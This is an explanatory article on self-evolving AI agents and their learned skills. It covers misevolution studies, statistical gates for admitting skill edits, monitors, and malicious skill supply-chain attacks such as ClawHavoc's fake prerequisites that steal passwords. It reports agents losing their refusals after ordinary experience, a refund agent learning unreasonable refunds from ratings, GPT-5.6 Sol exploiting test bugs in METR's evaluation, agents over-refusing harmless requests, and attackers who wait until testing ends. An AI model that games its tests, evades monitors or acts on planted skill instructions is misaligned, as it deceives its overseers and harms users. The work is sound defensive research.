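*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for any self-improvement that goes wrong in this way. The paper reports it in retrained models, stored memories, tools the agents made themselves and automatically optimised workflows. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair.

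In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent handled 100 simulated requests and remembered how each had gone. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then connected refunds with high ratings, and by the sixtieth request its safety had collapsed. No attacker was involved. The rating measured whether the customer was pleased and took no account of the shop's interests.

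Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. In browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of carrying them out rose from 37% to 51% when it learned as it worked. With filler text of the same length instead of experience, the rate was 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the saved experience, which shows how to complete a task but hardly ever when to decline one.

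This seems to contradict the control experiment in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, where harmless experience led to almost no harm, but Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests as the final tasks, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Harmless experience can make an agent more willing to do harm when asked, and malicious experience can lead it to do harm without being asked. A safety test with only one kind of request would miss one of these effects.

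### Which defences helped?

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, a defence that acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it retrieves one. A model reads each new skill together with its history and marks unsafe passages. A second component may delete or narrow these passages but not add text. Retrieval then favours skills with high usefulness and low risk, and the system retires a skill once it has been present at enough harmful outcomes. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

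They compared both versions with two existing security tools for OpenClaw and with a control that used SafeEvolve's machinery but looked only at usefulness. The results, in per cent, cover 150 tasks in fresh sessions, half with AutoSkill and half with EvoSkill:

| Defence | Unsafe skill loaded | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
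| ClawKeeper (safety skills, plug-ins and a separate watcher) | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SecureClaw (audit and fixed security rules) | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |

Every defence cut the harm by more than half. SafeEvolve had the lowest rate, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task out of 150, and the agent completed far more of its work with SecureClaw. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents loaded unsafe skills much less often. The control's result suggests that careful curation removes a good deal of harm even when nobody is looking for it. None of the defences did much to stop agents from carrying out malicious requests. During the learning phase, agents achieved the harmful goal in 66% to 69% of malicious tasks with a defence, compared with 70% without one.

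### When every check passes and the goal fails

A skill can also fail while its record still shows success, even when nobody, including the agent, has done anything wrong. *SCAFFOLD* gives the example of a backup skill whose test checks that the backup file exists and that its checksum, a short code computed from the contents, is correct. Then an upgrade changes how the database writes its data. The files still exist and the checksums still match, but nobody can restore the database from them.

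In the paper's notation, C(τ) = 1 means that a run τ met every monitored condition, and G(τ) = 1 means that it achieved the real goal. A run can meet every monitored condition without achieving the goal when the goal depends on something the monitor can't observe, or when whoever wrote the conditions left one out.

More checksum tests don't close this gap, because an intact file passes whether or not it can be restored. If a thousand further backups passed, the operator would be surer that the skill produces intact files, but the chance of a successful restoration would be as uncertain as before. The operator would learn more from a single attempt to restore the database.

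Programming benchmarks illustrate how large the gap can be. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), researchers took model-written solutions that had passed one benchmark's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming exercise website with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

### When the author is also the examiner

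The gap is harder to notice if the same model writes the skill, works out the specification, creates the tests and judges the results. *SCAFFOLD* warns that the favourable assessments may then all share the same misunderstanding of the goal, such as the refund agent confusing delivery with dispatch.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in ordinary programming. They had five models write solutions to exercises from three benchmarks and kept only faulty solutions whose faults were fairly hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty solutions, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

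Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from a new conversation detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't make up for having seen the code, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its own tests, and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code.

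The tests' expected answers probably explain this. Tests written from the description alone often triggered faulty behaviour in fewer programs than the other tests, but they marked it as wrong more often. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, so this explanation is an inference.

### What is a panel of judges worth?

An operator might ask several models for a verdict instead of one. How much this adds depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally reliable and every pair of them has errors with correlation ρ, their average verdict varies as much as that of

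n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With ρ = 0, ten judges count as ten. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding judges hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

*SCAFFOLD* offers the formula only as an illustration and advises against using it when the correlation is unknown. The correlation is usually unknown, because measuring it requires a set of cases with trusted answers.

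Three recent studies had such answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks machine-made labels for online shop products.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
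|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

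It's not clear that using judges from different companies solves the problem. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

The equivalent number also doesn't measure accuracy. The majority vote of the three frontier judges in the table was right in 93.3% of cases. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones but was right in 91.5%. And the formula assumes that the judges are answering the right question. If the refund specification uses "dispatched", ten fully independent judges that check the skill against it will all approve the same mistake.

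### When cheating counts as success

The number of successes also depends on what the tester counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

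| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Every row covers the same model and the same runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is more than twenty times as long as the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

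An admission gate for skills must also count runs that exploited a flaw in the test as either passes or failures. The choice matters more here because if such a run passes, the agent can save the exploit as a skill and use it again. Counting these runs as failures is better, but it works only when somebody detects the cheating.

### Evidence to set beside a success record

An independent outcome check tests the result using a source that neither the skill nor its author controls. For the backup skill, this means restoring the database on an empty machine. For the refund skill, it means comparing the payment provider's statement with amounts that a person worked out from the shop's rules. Such a check catches skills that pass their own tests but produce the wrong result, but the provider's statement wouldn't show that the refund skill had also copied an address to another server. Independent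 checks that take less work catch less. When Konstantinou and colleagues had a model write the tests in a new conversation, the tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

Separate safety tests check for things that must not happen, such as a second payment or a connection to an unknown server. The tester should run the same tasks in a fresh session with and without the skill, because an agent may behave badly for reasons unrelated to the skill. These tests catch only harms that somebody thought of and that the examiner recognises. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of them. Telling it to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%.

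Failures are also evidence of whether a skill is safe. When Mao and colleagues stopped SafeEvolve from counting harmful outcomes against the skills in use when they occurred, the rate of harm on harmless tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%. Saved refusals also help, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents with refusals in their memory began to turn down harmless requests too. For example, the shop's agent might learn from one fraudulent complaint to distrust every customer whose parcel arrived broken.

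A record of failures contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If the shop doesn't log outgoing connections, issue_refund will have no leaks on record, even if it leaks data. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved fairly openly. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

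## How many trials does an admission decision need?

Suppose the shop compares every test refund with the payment provider's statement and logs every outgoing connection, and version 3 of issue_refund handles all fifty test orders correctly. A skill that fails on one order in fifty would still have a 36% chance of passing all fifty, so the shop needs to know which failure rates it can rule out after a test with no failures.

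### A skill that has never failed

If a skill fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

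| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Voyager admitted a program after one success, which is consistent with any failure rate up to 95%. The shop's fifty orders are consistent with a wrong refund in about one case in 17.

The 95% describes the rule, not the individual skill. If the shop always requires 299 clean trials, a skill that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of being admitted. An admitted skill isn't necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how many bad skills the agent proposes.

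The shop can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but then it needs 473 trials to support the same 1%. It can't start with 299, see a failure and extend the test to 473, because a bad skill would then have two chances to pass. A skill with a failure rate of exactly 1% would be admitted 7.6% of the time.

An admission decision needs many more trials when some failures are normal and the question is whether the failure rate has risen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers simulated robots that come too close to each other in 45% of runs even when nobody interferes. Ruling out a rise to 46% would take at least 22,900 trials on average, and the study had 40. Halving the difference to be ruled out roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

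### Which trials count?

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will use the skill, and that the tester recognises every failure.

Running one order ten times shows whether the agent handles that order consistently, but shows little about how it handles other orders. If 299 trials consist of 30 different orders run about ten times each, and the mistakes depend on the order, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials of different orders would. Similarly, judges that make the same errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges.

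Even a representative sample can include too few cases of an important kind. If one order in ten comes from abroad, 299 trials include about 30 foreign orders, and 30 trials without a failure support a failure-rate bound no tighter than 9.5%. An operator who wants the 1% claim to hold for foreign orders needs 299 trials on foreign orders without a failure.

Trials that end without a result can also distort the record. If the payment system times out on difficult orders and the shop leaves those out, the skill will look more reliable than it is. Counting every time-out as a failure is the cautious choice.

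### Comparing an old version with a new one

For an edit to an existing skill, the question is instead whether the new version is better than the old one. SkillOpt, like most optimisers, keeps an edit if the average score on a set of validation tasks goes up. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average can rise even when the skill gets worse at some tasks, and that the best of several noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

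Suppose version 3 gets 70 of 100 test refunds right and version 4 gets 79. Version 4 could have fixed nine refunds and broken none, or fixed 29 and broken 20, and the totals don't distinguish these very different edits. SAGE, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, therefore runs both versions on the same tasks and counts only those whose result changed. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't help tell them apart.

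How many gains make up for a regression is the operator's choice. If a regression costs λ times as much as a gain is worth, an edit is worthwhile when

P(gain) > λ × P(regression)

Among the changed tasks, the share of gains must then exceed λ/(1 + λ). This break-even share is one half if gains and regressions weigh the same, and two thirds if a regression costs twice as much. The test calculates how likely it would be to see at least the observed number of gains if the true share were only at break-even. With w gains among m changed tasks, the p-value is

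p = P[Binomial(m, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w]

Suppose version 4 gained 12 refunds and lost 3. With equal weights, the calculation is the same as for at least 12 heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin:

p = (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

At the usual 5% level, the gate would accept the edit. If a regression counts twice as much as a gain, an edit breaks even when two-thirds of the changed tasks are gains. Testing against that share raises p to about 0.21, so the gate rejects the edit, even though 12 gains outweigh 3 regressions at double weight. The observed share of gains, 80%, is above two-thirds, but 15 changed tasks are too few to show that this wasn't luck. With 3 regressions, the edit would need 18 gains to pass.

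Code for this test should include the observed result in the sum. Counting only outcomes with more than 12 gains would give p = 0.004 instead of 0.018. It would also give p = 0 for an edit that changed nothing. Wang and colleagues specify p = 1 in that case, so that the gate keeps the old version.

SAGE also caps regressions as a share of the tasks the old version solved. Here that share is 3 out of 70, or 4.3%, so a cap of 2% would block the edit regardless of its gains. The cap applies to the observed share, which is an uncertain estimate of the true regression rate. Even with no regressions on the 70 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 4.2%.

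### What SAGE achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the gate on five benchmarks with four models. SkillOpt proposed all the edits, and each gate had the same number of proposals and the same token budget. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4 in per cent. The regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that the accepted edits broke.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, usual gate | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, usual gate | Final score, pairing without the test | Final score, SAGE |
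|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 36.5 | 0.0 | 34.15 | 46.58 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6 | 0.0 | 47.56 | 50.97 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (questions) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 81.71 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA Pro (documents) | 42.8 | 0.0 | 32.93 | 40.48 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 66.58 | 69.92 | 72.92 |

SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It lowered the regression rate in 19 of them and matched it in the other. The average gain over the usual gate was 8.73 points, of which 6.20 came from comparing results task by task and penalising regressions, and 2.53 from the significance test. An operator who can't run many trials can therefore get much of the benefit by listing the tasks an edit broke.

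The scores have no margins of error. The results also omit the starting skill's score and the number of edits each gate accepted, which matters because a gate that accepts no edits also has a regression rate of zero.

### Twenty worthless edits

The guarantee covers one comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser proposes a series of edits and the gate tests them all on the same validation tasks, so the chance of at least one error in a run can be much higher than in a single comparison.

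Suppose the refund agent proposes twenty edits, none of which improves anything, and the shop tests each independently at the 5% level. The chance that it admits at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the shop looked only at whether the average had risen, each worthless edit would have a chance of up to one half.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested that simpler rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The rule scored each edit on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 problems served as an audit. In runs with no real improvement to find, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits brought no benefit in the audit. The smallest model finished 4.9 points below its starting score, although that loss is uncertain because there were only three runs per model.

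A tester who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 gives each edit many chances to succeed by luck. If the optimiser learns from the validation scores, later edits may suit those particular tasks rather than refund tasks in general. Testing more edits, checking results early and reusing tasks each needs a different correction.

### Looking early without cheating

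PACE replaces the fixed-size test with a betting game that starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each task whose result changed is a bet of half the current balance on a gain, so a gain multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a regression multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the edit when the balance reaches 20.

If the edit is no better than the old version, the money doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. For a different error level α, the threshold is 1/α.

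After 12 gains and 3 regressions, the gate has

1.5^12 × 0.5^3 ≈ 16.2

This is just short of 20, so the gate does not yet accept the edit, even though it passed the fixed test. One more gain would bring the total to 24.3. If the first eight changed tasks had all been gains, the gate would have accepted the edit after those eight, without running the remaining trials.

ZayxShawn also hid one harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would be a large, real improvement. In every run, PACE made only that edit, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual gate. A fixed-size paired test also accepted only that edit, so the advantage of betting was that it needed fewer evaluations and was more flexible. With a milder harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average. The usual gate gained the full 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted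 were worthless or harmful. The experiments used small models from one family and three to five runs per setting.

A *confidence sequence* serves the same purpose as the bets. It gives a confidence interval after each trial, with a set probability, such as 95%, that every interval contains the true improvement. The tester can stop as soon as an interval lies entirely above zero.

Neither method corrects for testing twenty edits. PACE limits the chance of wrongly admitting each worthless edit to 5%, but the chance of admitting at least one out of twenty can still be 64%.

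### Sharing out an error budget

To control error over the whole run, the operator can set a limit on total error and give each edit a share of it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for systems that modify themselves. The older Gödel machine changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. The newer scheme replaces that proof with a statistical test.

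If the total error is δ, the k-th edit tested gets δ/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many edits are tested. With a total of 5%, the first edit gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth only 0.012%. An operator who knows there will be at most twenty edits can instead give each 0.25%.

The smaller the share, the more trials an edit needs. Suppose an edit changes the result of 15% of tasks and gains four for every one it loses, and the sample reflects this exactly. With equal weights, the exact test then requires:

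| Position of the edit | Error allowed | Changed tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alone | 5% | 15 | 100 |
| First of an unlimited series | 2.5% | 15 | 100 |
| Any of twenty, equal shares | 0.25% | 25 | about 167 |
| Twentieth of an unlimited series | 0.012% | 40 | about 267 |

The tester has to run every task twice, once with each version. Because of random variation, an edit of this quality would often miss the threshold at these sample sizes, so a team that wants to accept it reliably needs a larger sample.

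The budget works only if nobody can reset it. Failed and interrupted tests use up their share too. Wu and colleagues also require that the system freeze the candidate before it accesses the confirmation data, and that the agent have no access to the test program, the data or the record of the budget. In one of their experiments, a program proposed 40 changes to its numerical integration settings in each of 2,000 runs. When it accepted every change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one accepted change that brought no real improvement.

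*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a shrinking budget with confidence sequences and adds a correction for changes that an edit causes. For instance, if version 4 makes refunds easier, customers may send requests unlike those in the test. The gate widens its margin to allow for this and keeps the old version if the evidence is inconclusive. According to Wu and colleagues, the individual statistical tools are well established, but the combination has not been proved safe.

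### Accepting a few bad edits

Guaranteeing that not even one bad edit is accepted takes many trials over a long run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of bad edits among those accepted. Its gate, TRUST, counts an edit as bad only if it reduces performance by at least a chosen margin. Like Wu and colleagues' gate, TRUST spends a budget, but each accepted edit lets it allot more to the next. A language model also reviews each proposal and its history, and allots more of the budget to promising ones.

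In tests with two models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.59% of the edits that the usual gate accepted left the agent no better or made it worse. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%, even counting small losses. TRUST also had the highest average gain of the gates tested, at 24.84 points.

Losses within the margin can add up. With a margin of one point, ten accepted edits that each lose 0.9 points would reduce performance by nine points, though none would count as bad. A limit on the share of bad edits is also unsuitable for some harms. The shop could tolerate one slightly worse edit in twenty, but not one that leaks card data.

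TRUST reuses its validation tasks and makes the test harder whenever it draws a task it has drawn before. The operator chooses the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the actual bias from reuse. New tasks avoid that assumption, but someone has to provide both the tasks and their correct answers. If each of the twenty edits needs 167 new refunds, the shop must work out 3,340 answers by hand.

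### When a gate adds little

This effort is worthwhile only if a fair number of proposals are bad. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) tested when a retrained model should replace the old one in programs that detect attacks on computer networks. Operators retrain these programs as traffic changes.

Validation helped when the new model was at a disadvantage, such as having 512 training examples per class when the old one had 2,000. When both models had equal amounts of data and each prepared its own inputs, validation brought no benefit on average, and a strict gate did measurable harm in one setting. In all 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, replacing the model every time did at least as well as never replacing it.

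These models are ordinary classifiers that didn't write their own updates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to self-written skills, which often made agents worse in SkillsBench. But it is a reason to measure how often proposals are bad before adopting a strict gate. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that giving the new model more data improved results on all three of their benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, so improving the proposals can be an alternative to making the tests stricter.

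### An adversary that waits

All the calculations so far assume that the skill will behave in use as it did in the trials. An attacker can break that assumption. Singh's October 2026 study considers an attacker who can tamper with what an agent reads, learns when the agent has passed its test, and keeps that access afterwards. The attacker starts tampering only after the test is over.

No choice of test prevents this, because during the trials the system behaves exactly like a harmless one. Suppose admission allows H further uses without inspection, the attack raises the rate of harm from c to v, and the gate admits harmless systems with probability at least a. The expected extra harm is then at least

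H × (v − c) × a

Suppose the shop admits 80% of harmless skills for 1,000 refunds each, and an attack makes half of those refunds wrong. The expected number of wrong refunds per harmless skill considered is then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400. More trials before admission reduce this number only if they also cause the shop to reject more harmless skills.

Singh tested the prediction on simulated banking tasks. After an agent passed its test, it received four more tasks twice, once with the attack and once without. Over 48 such comparisons, the attack succeeded in 96 of 192 tasks. Without the attack, the agent did no harm in 191 tasks, and the remaining one timed out. Counting that time-out as harm, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks. A language model given only unreliable hints about whether the test was over also managed to time its attacks.

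Monitoring an agent after admission, with the power to stop it, helps reduce violations. Over 24 tasks, an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and its current reading caused 3.81 violations on average, compared with 12 without a monitor. But the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs, and the agents carried out only about half of their tasks, so part of the reduction came from their doing less work.

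### The gate that admitted nothing

Earlier in the project, Singh had run a simulation in which a gate had to decide for each of 16 candidates whether it could rule out a high rate of harm. Over 31,000 episodes, the gate made 496,000 decisions and never gave this assurance. It therefore met the requirement of at most 5% false assurances, but failed the plan's requirement to clear at least 80% of the harmless systems. A candidate needed at least 23 clean trials to be cleared, and the procedure for allocating trials never gave any candidate more than 13. The gate left 472,650 decisions open and identified the candidate as harmful in the other 23,350.

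This gate was perfect if judged only by its error rate. Singh concludes that anyone comparing gates must fix a minimum rate at which they admit harmless systems. Wu and colleagues make the same point about refusing every edit. Before testing starts, the operator should therefore calculate the chance of admitting a skill that is too bad and the chance of admitting one that is good enough.

For the shop, a refund skill that fails once in 1,000 cases might be good enough, while one that fails once in 100 might not be. Requiring 299 trials with no failures keeps the chance of admitting the worse skill below 5%, but it also rejects the better one 26% of the time. Requiring 473 trials with at most one failure still keeps the chance of admitting the worse skill below 5%, and it admits the better one 92% of the time.

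## Can scanning and signing vouch for someone else's skill?

The shop knows where issue_refund came from, because its own agent wrote it. Suppose it also wants track_parcel, which looks up delivery dates on a carrier's website and comes from an unknown publisher. The shop could run 299 trials, but a dishonest publisher can make the skill behave well until the trials end. Public registries therefore offer other evidence, such as a signature, a scan result or a download count.

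### What each check establishes

A *hash* is a checksum that in practice changes whenever the file does. A publisher signs a skill by using a secret key to endorse its hash. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes how to check such a signature with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. The checking program confirms that the certificate is valid and names the expected publisher, that the signature matches the hash, and that the signature appears in a public log from which entries can't be removed.

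| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the same files that somebody reviewed | Whether the review was any good |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key endorsed exactly these files | Whether the publisher is honest and careful, and whether somebody stole the key |
| Scan | The scanner found none of the warning signs it looks for | Harm that it doesn't recognise, and later changes |
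| Download count | The registry recorded that many downloads | Whether anybody read the skill, and whether the downloads were genuine |

None of these checks shows what a skill will do, and even an honest publisher can make a risky one. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku devices, written by a known maintainer of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The skill does its job, but it also accepts commands through two poorly disclosed channels without clear access control. A signature would have confirmed who wrote the skill without revealing those channels.

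### ClawHub before and after scanning

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload to it, according to The Hacker News. On 1 February, the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) classed 341 of them as malicious and attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills looked like ordinary tools, such as video summarisers, but included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

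Koi sells protection against such attacks, so its figures need outside support. OpenSourceMalware separately found 386 skills from the same campaign, and Trend Micro, another security vendor, analysed the malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later confirmed the pattern, finding that 607 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it examined used a fake prerequisite.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones. Popularity would be weak evidence even without such fraud, because few users leave any sign that they examined a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.9% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment.

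ClawHub first let users report skills, and it hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. In the same month as the audit, it added automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a bundle and computes its hash.
2. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise it uploads the bundle.
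3. A language model examines the instructions and scripts for risky behaviour, such as running downloaded code.
4. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks the download of malicious ones.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

OpenClaw's announcement warns users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". It adds that harmful instructions written in ordinary language won't match a virus signature.

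Malicious skills remained a problem after scanning began. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analysed 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, most of them from a small number of publishers. The scanner did not miss all of these, since ClawHub keeps suspicious skills available with a warning. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

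### Skills that change after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated a different weakness with a harmless skill of its own. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to an outside web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. All the scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents and collected only their users' email addresses.

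In August, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported a real attack on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. According to TechRadar, the copies did nothing malicious until they had enough downloads. The attackers then added instructions to steal passwords and access keys. Zenity, which is also a security vendor, found that one family of these skills displayed more than 1.7 million installs. One person can account for several installs, and nobody knows how many users lost data. Archived pages show the skills on the registry's trending list on 11 July, three weeks before Zenity noticed them.

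A review applies to the files and outside content as they were when the reviewer examined them. On skills.sh, the files changed, so comparing hashes would have revealed the difference. In AIR's demonstration, the instructions on the web page could change while the files stayed the same, so the file hashes would still have matched.

### How many public skills are harmful?

The first large survey, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), collected skills from two registries in December 2025. It removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. According to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of these matched at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake that an attacker could exploit.

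*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the survey's scanner had a precision of 86.7%, so roughly one in seven of its findings was a false alarm. It also describes a follow-up study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, which searched 98,380 skills for deliberate attacks and confirmed 157. The vendor Snyk reported 283 ClawHub skills with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys, according to TechInformed.

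| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February (vendor) | 2,857 | Malicious, by Koi's own review | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February (vendor) | Over 10,700 | Malicious, by Koi's own review | About 7.7% |
| Snyk (vendor) | 3,984 | Critical flaws that expose passwords or keys | 7.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
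| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | Malicious, confirmed by running skills and by manual review | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |

The studies' results differ mostly because they counted different things. A skill with broad permissions and vague documentation may be suspicious or vulnerable without being an attack. The results also depend on how much each study checked the skills it flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* started with 2,473 candidates from its automatic analysis, and only a quarter of them were malicious.

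Confirmed cases can also be wrong. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 157 skills that the follow-up study had confirmed as malicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if it was designed to harm its user, and 95 met that standard. Another 34 were harmless, and the rest were either risky without bad intent or impossible to judge. Duplicates inflate counts as well. When Yang and colleagues removed copies from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 193 remained, and they confirmed 148 of these as malicious.

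Some published percentages of malicious skills use the wrong denominator. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's statement that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, although 824 out of 10,700 is about 8%. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that 1,184 malicious packages also made up roughly 20% of listed skills. That count comes from the security firm Antiy and, according to Bhardwaj, covers the registry's historical repository, so it can't be divided by the number of skills listed on a single day.

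The share of malicious skills also depends on the date and the registry. ClawHavoc's uploads were concentrated in a few weeks when ClawHub was still small, so an audit from early February found a much higher share than one from April. For a shop choosing a skill from ClawHub today, the April figure of about one in a hundred is probably the best available, but takedowns and new campaigns can change the share within weeks.

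### How often are scanners wrong?

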